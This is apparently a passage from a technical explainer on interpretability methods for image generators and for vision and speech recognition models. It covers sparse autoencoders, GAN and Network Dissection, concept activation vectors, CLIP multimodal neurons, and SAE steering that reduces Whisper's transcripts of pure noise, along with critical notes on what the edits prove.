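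Fine-tuning the encoder restores detail but makes diffusion harder. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, explaining 90% of the variance in DINOv2's 1,024-dimensional codes took 672 principal components before fine-tuning and 129 afterwards. A network trained to predict the velocity ε − x₀ (the noise minus the clean code) has to predict noise in all 1,024 directions, including the many in which the codes now barely vary, and this uses much of its capacity. Training the network to predict x₀ instead avoided this problem and improved the pictures.

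Fine-tuning can also damage the properties that made the code useful. In *DecQ*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) left the encoder frozen and took the missing detail from its intermediate layers. *RPiAE* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that penalises drift from the original code.

### Inversion

Inversion means finding a code for an existing picture, usually in order to edit it. A VAE's encoder does this in one pass. For a generator G without an encoder, a program can start from any code z and adjust it to reduce

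‖G(z) − x‖²

Another method, for diffusion models, runs the denoising steps backwards from the picture's code to noise that would regenerate the picture. The result is approximate because each backward step uses the velocity at a slightly different point than generation would.

A search may find several codes that reproduce the same picture. For example, if G(z) = z₁ + z₂ and the number 3 stands for the picture, then (1, 2) and (10, −7) both reproduce it exactly. If training used only codes near zero, (10, −7) is far from the codes the generator was trained on. In a real generator, editing such a code may have unpredictable effects.

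A code can also reconstruct images perfectly without having meaningful directions. An encrypted image file can be decrypted to recover the exact picture, but no fixed change to its bytes adds a smile to every portrait. A code can also mix properties together. Suppose one code stores smile and brightness as (s, b) and another stores them as (s + b, s − b). With suitable decoders, both can reproduce every picture, but increasing only the first number of the second code changes both smile and brightness.

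The encoder that reconstructs images best is not always the best one for generating them. Of the encoders that Zheng and colleagues tested, MAE gave the best reconstructions, with an rFID of 0.16. But probes on its activations classified objects correctly only 68% of the time, and generators trained on DINOv2 codes produced better images than those trained on MAE codes.

### Units that draw trees

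Before diffusion became dominant, many image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN's generator turns a random code into a picture in one pass, and it trains against a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for features in the generator's hidden units. Each unit has a value at every position, so its values form a heat map.

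They enlarged each heat map to the size of the picture, kept the positions above a threshold, and compared them with a map of every pixel that belonged to, say, a tree. The usual score for such comparisons is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. Two regions of 100 pixels each that share 50 pixels have an IoU of 50/150, or about 0.33.

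A high score shows only a correlation, so the team also forced groups of units off or on and counted tree pixels. The count fell when the units that matched trees were off and rose when they were on. *On the Units of GANs* (2019), a shorter account of the work, adds that switching off the units responsible for visual flaws improved the pictures.

### Sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo

Early diffusion models mostly used U-Nets, which shrink the noisy code to a small grid of vectors, called the bottleneck, and then enlarge it again. Skip connections carry information directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) credits Kwon and colleagues with showing that directions in this kind of network can have consistent meanings. Park and colleagues later used the Jacobian between the network's input and its bottleneck to find directions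 for editing images.

Surkov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on SDXL Turbo, which can generate a picture in one to four steps. Of the 11 blocks that use the prompt, they chose the four with the largest effect on the picture and collected what each added at every position for 1.5 million prompts. Their best SAEs had 5,120 latents, with 160 active at each position. They trained the SAEs on one-step generation, but the SAEs also worked on four-step generation and on the original SDXL model.

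To test the latents, researchers generated two pictures from the same noise with slightly different prompts, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same phrase with "bunny" in place of "pig". They then ran the bunny prompt again, subtracting some of the bunny's latents and adding some of the pig's. A good edit should make the picture match the pig prompt better without changing much else.

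SAE latents achieved a better balance than neurons or whole activations for eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, because the object often moved elsewhere in the picture instead of disappearing. Transferring the whole difference in activations also worked very well, and the SAE edits came closer to its results as they included more latents. The SAE therefore mainly offered finer control over how much to transfer.

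Manual edits suggested that one early block sets the composition, a later one adds details, and the last controls colour and style. Counts of the latents used for each kind of edit partly agreed with this, but they included few latents from the composition block. The counts reflect which latents differed most between the two runs, and these may not be the ones with the largest effect.

Many models need extra care because they run twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference:

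guided output = with prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

If an edit shifts both outputs by δ, the difference between them stays the same, so the guided output moves by only δ. If it shifts the first by δ and the second by −δ, the guided output moves by (1 + 2w)δ, or 15δ when w is 7. Surkov and colleagues therefore added latents in one run and subtracted them in the other when they edited SDXL.

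### Layout comes before style

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They labelled each latent with the objects that appeared where it was active, then used the labels to predict where each object in a new prompt would appear.

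At the first step, before the model had produced any recognisable output, predictions from the bottleneck had an average IoU of about 0.26. Two regions of equal size with that IoU share about 41% of their area. Always guessing the centre of the image would also overlap with many objects, so this score alone is modest evidence. Accuracy had nearly stopped improving by the middle of the process.

The team got stronger evidence by editing the latents. They tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture by amplifying that object's latents there and suppressing them elsewhere.

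| Stage of the edit | Attempt to move an object | Attempt to change the style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Worked | Changed the layout instead |
| Middle | Failed and caused distortions | Worked and preserved the layout |
| Late | Changed only small details | Changed only fine texture |

One middle-stage edit turned a teacup into a book instead of moving the large book already in the picture. Early-stage edits had to be strong, probably because skip connections and the run without the prompt both bypass the edited activations.

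Averaging helps to explain why the network can work out large shapes long before details. At t = 0.9, the noisy code is a tenth picture and nine tenths noise, so no single position is readable. Averaging over a region of 256 positions makes the noise 16 times smaller, about 0.06, which is less than the picture's 0.1.

### Removing a concept

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used SAEs to stop Stable Diffusion 1.5 from drawing chosen styles or objects. To find the latents for "cartoon", for example, they computed each latent's share of all latent activity on cartoon prompts and subtracted its share on other prompts. During generation, they set the highest-scoring latents to negative values wherever those latents were unusually active.

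They tested the method on a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects, using a copy of the model fine-tuned on those styles and objects. They used image classifiers to evaluate the results.

| What the method removed | Target no longer recognised | Other styles or objects of the same kind still recognised | The picture's object or style still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A style | 97% | 99% | 98% |
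| An object | 84% | 90% | 77% |

The method removed styles better overall than any of nine other methods. Removing objects had more side effects, since the classifier then failed to recognise the requested style in 23% of pictures. SalUn, which changes the model's weights, did better on all three measures for objects.

The SAE method slows generation by about 10%. It resisted prompts designed to bring the removed concept back, but it leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can skip the filter. It was also less accurate for concepts missing from the SAE's training data. *SAEmnesia* (2025) suggests that unsupervised training may also cause difficulty by spreading one concept over several latents, and proposes using labels during SAE training to address this.

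### Diffusion transformers

Most newer diffusion models use transformers instead of U-Nets. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on two of these transformer models. One SAE explained 99.97% of the variance but used only 1.5% of its latents, which is another example of a poor dictionary giving good reconstruction.

The method uses SigLIP 2, a model that compares pictures with text, to find a latent whose most activating image patches match a request such as "red dress". Searching for "red dress" directly can return a latent for dresses. Subtracting the representation of "dress" from that of "red dress" puts more weight on the colour and gave better results with every dictionary tested.

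The team then added the latent's direction inside the target region at every step. Across 1,000 test cases, the best dictionaries achieved up to 86% of the improvement achieved by adding a direction computed from activations for the original and desired pictures. These figures may be too high, because the team used the best strength for each case and used SigLIP 2 both to choose the latents and to score the results. In one example, doubling the strength made the dress no redder but nearly doubled the change outside it.

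In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built transcoders and attribution graphs for FLUX.1 [schnell], which generates pictures in four steps. The model keeps separate activations for text and image positions in its early layers. In graphs for 20 image features, the text positions' share of the influence fell from 90% at the first step to 5% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of pictures, but suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it.

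The graphs also showed features that suppress alternatives. One feature is active on the word "dog" and suppresses features for cats. Reversing this feature alone never turned a dog into a cat, and suppressing the dog features alone did so in 1 of 36 pictures. Combining the two edits, at weaker strengths, turned the dog into a cat in 36% of pictures. Because the edit strengths differed, the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the suppressing feature.

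FLUX also tends to draw stop signs red even when the prompt asks for white. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red together with three other features, and compared methods for choosing those three. One person judged 240 pictures for each method without knowing which method had produced them.

| How the team chose the three extra features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
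| No edit | 36% | 1% |
| Red feature only | 56% | 0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64% | 0.4% |
| Most distinctive compared with a neutral prompt | 23% | 76% |
| Most often active alongside the red feature | 77% | 22% |
| Attribution graph | 82% | 14% |

The graph was better than the next-best method at producing the right colour, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also destroyed fewer objects. For "a blue strawberry", however, it destroyed the object in all 30 pictures, perhaps because redness is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable. In graphs for image features, identified features accounted for 46% of the target's input and errors for 30%, so much of the computation remains unexplained.

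### Generators that predict image tokens

Some image generators produce pictures the way language models produce text. *Progressive Checkerboards for Autoregressive Multiscale Image Generation* (2026) describes the usual method, in which an autoencoder maps each patch of a picture to one of a fixed set of codes, a transformer predicts these codes one at a time, and a decoder turns the complete sequence into pixels.

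*LOCUS* (Huang, 2026) studied Janus-Pro, which generates each image as 576 tokens, row by row from the top. A linear probe read an object's colour from the model's activations with 67% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing among ten colours. An SAE found 148 latents for particular colours. Yet adding a colour direction to the first tokens overrode the colour in the prompt only 27% of the time, about as often as adding a random direction. Adding the colour direction to every token almost always overrode the prompt's colour.

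To find where each property is set, Huang generated pictures from pairs of prompts such as "a red car" and "a blue car", and copied activations from one run into part of the other. Copying them for the first 48 tokens changed the number of objects half the time. Changing position as often took 84 tokens, and changing colour, size or material took between 163 and 232. Huang counted an edit as a success only if the new picture resembled the original, because a plain red image would otherwise pass a test for red.

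These tokens come from the top of the picture, so the results might reflect only where objects appear. When Huang moved the object from the top to the centre, the tokens needed for its colour moved down too. But copying only tokens from the bottom third never changed the colour, even though some objects were there, so the order in which the model generates tokens probably still matters.

Two other token-based models also set position before colour. Adjusting the tokens that matter for whichever property was wrong in a picture fixed 48% of failures on a standard test, compared with 37% when the method always adjusted the first tokens.

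Some newer generators predict a coarse version of the whole picture and then progressively finer ones. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) introduces a method for tracking concepts across the layers, scales and positions of these models, which researchers had barely studied.

### What a successful edit proves

A researcher can find a smile direction in the latent code by subtracting the mean code of faces without smiles from the mean code of faces with smiles. If adding this direction to a new code makes the decoder produce a smile, the direction controls the decoder's output. The experiment doesn't show how the network that generates codes produces smiles, because it never edits that network.

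A direction inside the network can also produce a smile when added, even if the network never uses it to make smiles. Suppose the size of a smile is a + b, where a and b are the strengths of two directions, and the network always leaves a at 0 and uses b. Adding 1 to a produces a smile, but setting a to 0 while the network generates a smiling face changes nothing. A better test than adding a direction is to remove it during generation and see whether only the smile disappears.

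Most of the edits described here add something to a picture, so they show that a feature can control the output rather than that the model normally uses it. Removing cats from FLUX's images comes closer to testing normal use, and the failure of late edits suggests that the features matter at a particular stage. But many of Mazur and colleagues' edits multiplied a feature's strength by −60 or −80, and Cywiński and Deja also pushed latents below zero, so these edits did more than remove a feature.

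Huang's experiments have the opposite limitation. They show which tokens carry the colour but don't identify the direction the model uses, because the copy includes everything that differs between the two runs. The copied activations do come from a normal run, so the model can produce each of them by itself, and copying from a picture that differed in some other property almost never changed the colour.

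## Features in vision and speech recognition models

An image classifier only has to choose a label, not produce every pixel as an image generator does. It can discard lighting, background and pose, which usually don't change the label. A choice among 1,000 equally likely labels carries about 10 bits of information, compared with about 1.2 million bits in an uncompressed 224 by 224 pixel colour picture.

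A recognition model's output determines what information the model can discard. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, turns a picture into an embedding that should match the picture's caption, so anything a caption might mention is useful. A speech recogniser needs the words but not the speaker's voice. In practice, models keep more than they need. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) cites evidence that the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, captures background noise, emotion and the speaker's identity. A clear feature for a speaker's voice may therefore have no effect on the transcript.

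Researchers can check features in vision and speech recognition models against the known content of an image or recording. They can mark the pixels that show a tree, label when each speech sound occurs in a recording, or draw a picture that contains only the shape a feature supposedly detects.

### Feature visualization

Many vision models are convolutional networks, in which each neuron applies the same weights at every position and so produces a heat map. Feature visualization constructs a picture that strongly activates a chosen neuron. A program starts from random pixels x and repeatedly changes them in the direction that increases the neuron's activation a(x):

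x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here η sets the size of each step. If a(x) = 2x₁ − x₂, the program brightens the first pixel and darkens the second.

Adjusting a picture step by step to activate a neuron, without restrictions, usually produces fine patterns that look like noise to people. Researchers therefore penalise such patterns, or shift, rotate and rescale the picture between steps so that only patterns robust to these changes remain. The result shows something that activates the neuron strongly, but not everything that activates it, and real photographs may never contain anything like it.

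### Network Dissection

In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which uses intersection over union (IoU) to score how well each neuron's heat map matches labelled regions of real pictures. For each neuron, they set a threshold that only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset exceeded, and they counted the neuron as a detector if its best IoU with any labelled concept was above 0.04. The same group later used IoU to score neurons in image generators.

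This cutoff is less lax than it looks. If dogs cover 2% of all positions, even a neuron that exceeds its threshold only on dogs has an IoU of 0.5/2 = 0.25. But a neuron can also pass with an overlap of about 0.1% of positions, since 0.1/(0.5 + 2 − 0.1) is about 0.04. Four-fifths of the positions where that neuron exceeds its threshold are outside dogs, so "dog detector" is a poor description of it.

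The team also rotated a network's activations at random, which preserves all the information in them. Far fewer rotated directions than neurons matched a concept, though other directions might match concepts better than neurons do.

### Concept activation vectors

Concept activation vectors (CAVs), introduced by Kim and colleagues in 2018, test whether a concept affects a particular label. To study stripes, a researcher trains a linear probe to separate activations for striped pictures from activations for random ones. The probe's direction v is the CAV. For each picture x of a zebra, the researcher then computes

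S(x) = ∇(zebra score) · v

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the activation. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S(x) = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small push towards stripes raises the zebra score. The concept's score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

A high score can arise by chance. If the gradient is almost the same for every zebra picture, nearly any direction will score close to 0 or close to 1. The researcher therefore repeats the procedure with different random pictures, and also trains CAVs to separate one random set from another. A t-test compares the two groups of scores:

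t = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²)/n)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average scores, s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations, and n the number of runs in each group. Suppose the stripe CAVs average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the random CAVs average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 20 runs in each group, t is about 4.4, which is clearly significant, but with three runs it falls to about 1.7 and the difference is no longer significant.

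The score counts only the sign of each effect. If stripes raised the zebra output by a negligible amount on every picture, they would still get a perfect score. The test also measures how the output responds to a small change along the CAV, so it does not show what would happen if the stripes were removed.

### Two examples from InceptionV1

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described two examples from InceptionV1, a Google classifier, that did much to make superposition the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons. In the first, neuron 4e:55 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the second, a car feature fed into several neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. The team thought the network was storing the car feature across these dog neurons and that later layers could recover it.

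In October 2026, Cammarata argued that he and his co-authors had misread both. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article on his essay, describes the new readings. Neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, flames and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat. Round things such as balls and wheels drive it in the negative direction. These negative values may help a researcher recognise what the neuron computes, but InceptionV1 sets them to zero, so the neuron cannot signal roundness to later layers.

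The supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Cammarata blames the earlier label on feature visualization, which searches for a picture that strongly activates a neuron. InceptionV1's training pictures included far more dogs than cars, and the search tended to drift towards dogs. He now guides the search with activations from real pictures and checks the results with ablations. He also found no later neuron that uses the combination of "dog" neurons to detect a car, although the superposition account requires one.

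The V-shape reading conflicts with earlier reports. The introductory explainer *what are polysemantic neurons* says researchers had already looked for a quality that cats and cars might share, such as sleekness. A neuron that detected sleekness should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but neurons of this kind responded only to cats and cars. Plain drawings could settle the matter. If 4e:55 detects V shapes, it should respond to a V on a blank background but not to a cat's face redrawn without one.

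### Changing the network

Cammarata also changed InceptionV1's architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, while keeping the network's size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons did not cause the mess in that layer. The layer has 1,024 neurons for about 1,000 labels, enough for one neuron per label. But because it had enough neurons, a clean last layer is weak evidence about layers where features may greatly outnumber neurons. Cammarata reports that the modified network is legible throughout, in versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars, where a larger version had several neurons for different kinds of car.

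Leiphone describes a more extreme test, in which Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The layer has no residual connection that would let information bypass it. Each of the ten neurons remained interpretable but responded to a wider range of features. One neuron responded to curves and rings, replacing about ten detectors for curves at different angles.

Under superposition, unrelated shapes would be expected to activate the same neuron, but this layer is an easy case for Cammarata's account. In the toy model of superposition, packing extra features into a layer helped only when those features were rarely active, but most photographs contain curves. Compressing a later layer that represents rare objects would be a harder test.

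The change to the architecture also leaves the original network partly unexplained. When Cammarata retrained that network without the change, its deep layers were still messy. He followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret through training and concluded that they had spread into related patterns, but this conclusion depends on his judgement of which patterns are related.

### Directions that explain more than neurons

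Even without superposition, other directions may be easier to understand than neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, another early image classifier. The most important components explained the network more completely than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found the components significantly easier to interpret.

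Principal components capture more variance than any equal number of other orthogonal directions, so a variance-based measure of completeness will always favour them. This explains part of the result. The user study does not have this problem, and the components also strongly affected what the network did.

This result challenges Cammarata's other claim, that neurons are the right units to study, though it is not evidence of superposition because the components are all at right angles. He could reply that AlexNet lacks the architectural changes that made InceptionV1's neurons clean. Running Dey and colleagues' comparison on his modified network would show whether principal components still have an advantage there.

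Other studies also favour directions over neurons. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* (2023) used an automated measure of interpretability, checked against human judgements, to find meaningful directions in convolutional networks that did not align with single neurons. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested people's understanding directly and found that learned dictionaries were a better basis than neurons. It also found ResNet50 more interpretable than the other networks compared, but only when using dictionaries.

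SAEs have produced mixed results on InceptionV1. In its early layers, they found curve detectors that filled gaps between the known ones and split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts. But according to Leiphone, Cammarata found that SAE features responded to a several times broader range of patterns than the original neurons.

Several researchers doubt the essay changes much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but not a significant update for the field. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of leading models' internals that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

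### Pictures and written words in CLIP

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and training makes the embeddings of matching images and texts more similar. To classify an image, a researcher writes a short caption for each possible label and picks the label whose caption embedding is most similar to the image's embedding.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues found neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to the same concept in several forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and images of the word "spider".

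These neurons may explain why written labels can fool CLIP. The model classified a Granny Smith apple correctly, but when the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on the apple, it gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7%. Reading the words in a picture helps CLIP in training because captions often repeat them.

The apple example shows that CLIP uses writing, but not which neurons are responsible. Another attack started from a particular neuron, which responded to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$". The team therefore predicted that dollar signs would make CLIP more likely to classify an image as a piggy bank. When they added dollar signs to a photograph of a dog, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank. This result supports the team's account of the neuron, although the dollar signs will have affected other neurons too.

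### Dictionaries for CLIP and DINOv2

SAEs can also find features in CLIP, and the most direct test of these features is to edit them and see how the output changes in a model that uses CLIP. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) did this with LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They changed what LLaVA wrote by editing SAE latents in CLIP, without editing the language model.

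Image generators provide another test by showing the effects of edits. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) edited CLIP embeddings and used UnCLIP to generate pictures from them. Its method replaces the less useful SAE latents with units for concepts that a researcher names in advance. Its example pictures tended to be less noisy than those made with ordinary SAE latents, but some edits failed with both methods.

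*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) tested whether SAE directions could improve CLIP's classifications without labelled examples. The size of the dictionary hardly mattered.

| Dictionary size, relative to the activation | Active latents | Correct first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 128 | 64.61% |
| 8 times | 128 | 64.56% |
| 4 times | 64 | 64.54% |

Accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across a fourfold range of dictionary sizes and an eightfold range of sparsity. This stability makes the method easy to set up, but it is not evidence that the latents are the model's own features, because accuracy would be just as stable if the edit had little effect.

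Since DINOv2 learns from unlabelled pictures, its training does not specify which distinctions matter. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a dictionary of 32,000 directions on its activations and examined which of these features different tasks use. Classifiers relied partly on features that are active everywhere in a picture except on the object to be classified. A researcher who looked only at the highlighted pixels would call such a feature "background", although its absence from one region identifies the object. Models that outlined objects relied more on boundary features.

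### Sounds in Whisper and HuBERT

Whisper's encoder turns a recording into a series of activations, one for each short stretch of sound, or frame. Its decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper small and of HuBERT, a speech model that learns by predicting hidden stretches of audio. Each SAE had 6,144 latents, with about 50 active per frame.

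Some latents in speech models responded to laughter, sighs, sneezes or whispering, and two in HuBERT marked where speech begins and ends. The best latent for whispering was far from reliable, with an F1 score of 0.6 (1 is perfect). No single latent reliably detected breathing or animal sounds.

Automatic descriptions worked better for sounds such as alarms and birdsong than for speech. One latent responded to the syllable "ba", but its description was "a man is speaking". The model that described the audio had learned mainly from music and other sounds, so it missed phonetic detail.

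The team looked for phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, by labeling a latent with a phoneme if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames where the latent was active. They counted a frame as correct if at least one active latent had the right label, and accuracy was 92% for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This test is generous because a frame with ten active latents, all labeled differently, counts as correct even if only one label is right.

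The latents also depended on the random seed, much more in some layers than in others. In HuBERT, only 7% of latents at layer 1 had a counterpart in a second run, compared with 70% at layer 10 and 51% at layer 12. Only about 3% of HuBERT's latents at layer 12 had a counterpart in Whisper.

The researchers progressively deleted the SAE latents most useful for recognising the letter "A" and measured how well a classifier could still recognise spoken vowels from the SAE's reconstruction. Deleting 19% of all latents almost eliminated recognition of "A", while the other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27% had been deleted. The information about "A" is therefore partly separate from the information about other vowels, but spread over more than a thousand latents. The experiment measured only the classifier's recognition of vowels, so it does not show whether Whisper would have left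 "A" out of a transcript.

### Steering Whisper away from invented speech

Whisper sometimes outputs fluent sentences for recordings that contain only noise. Its filter discards a segment if the model assigns low probabilities to both the presence of speech and the transcript, but many invented sentences get through.

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these errors from SAE latents, then shifted the 100 most predictive latents in the direction that predicted fewer errors. The share of noise recordings that Whisper treated as speech fell from 37% to 11% on average. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the strength of the edit raised the word error rate to 98%.

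An overlapping team, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, then tested the method on more data. For each selected latent, they changed the strength z to

z′ = z ± αz̄

where z̄ is the latent's average strength and α sets the size of the edit. They subtracted from latents that predicted invented speech and added to those that predicted its absence. For comparison, they also steered with a difference of means. The table shows results for Whisper small, with errors measured on one English dataset and one Chinese dataset.

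| Edit | Noise that passed the filter | English word errors | Chinese character errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 3.5% | 27% |
| Difference of means, last layer | 66% | 3.5% | 33% |
| 25 SAE latents, last layer | 14% | 4.5% | 93% |
| 25 SAE latents, first layer | 0.9% | 124% | 128% |

After the edit to the first layer, the model transcribed almost no noise as speech, but the edit also ruined the transcripts of real speech. (The error rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.) A low rate of invented speech therefore does not by itself show that an edit has a specific effect.

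Even the edit to the last layer made Chinese transcripts almost useless. The team suggests this is because the SAE's training data contained no Chinese speech. Replacing activations with the SAE's unedited reconstruction raised the Chinese error rate from 27% to 36%, averaged over the layers, so reconstruction error explains only part of the damage. The edit itself probably disturbed information that Whisper needs for Chinese.

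These results show that changing the latents can change the transcript, but not that the latents normally cause invented speech, because the edit can push latents far below zero. The team also tried multiplying the latents' strengths instead of adding to them, which left inactive latents at zero. When they edited only a few latents, multiplying was less effective than adding. Much of the effect may therefore come from changing inactive latents rather than from removing something Whisper was using.

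On the larger Whisper large-v3, the best SAE edit reduced the share of noise that passed the filter from 87% to 27%. Calm-Whisper, an earlier method, instead fine-tunes the few decoder attention heads that contribute most to invented speech. On a set of city sounds, it let through 16% of recordings, compared with 20% for the SAE edit. It also had a lower error rate on clear English speech (2.2% against 3.7%).
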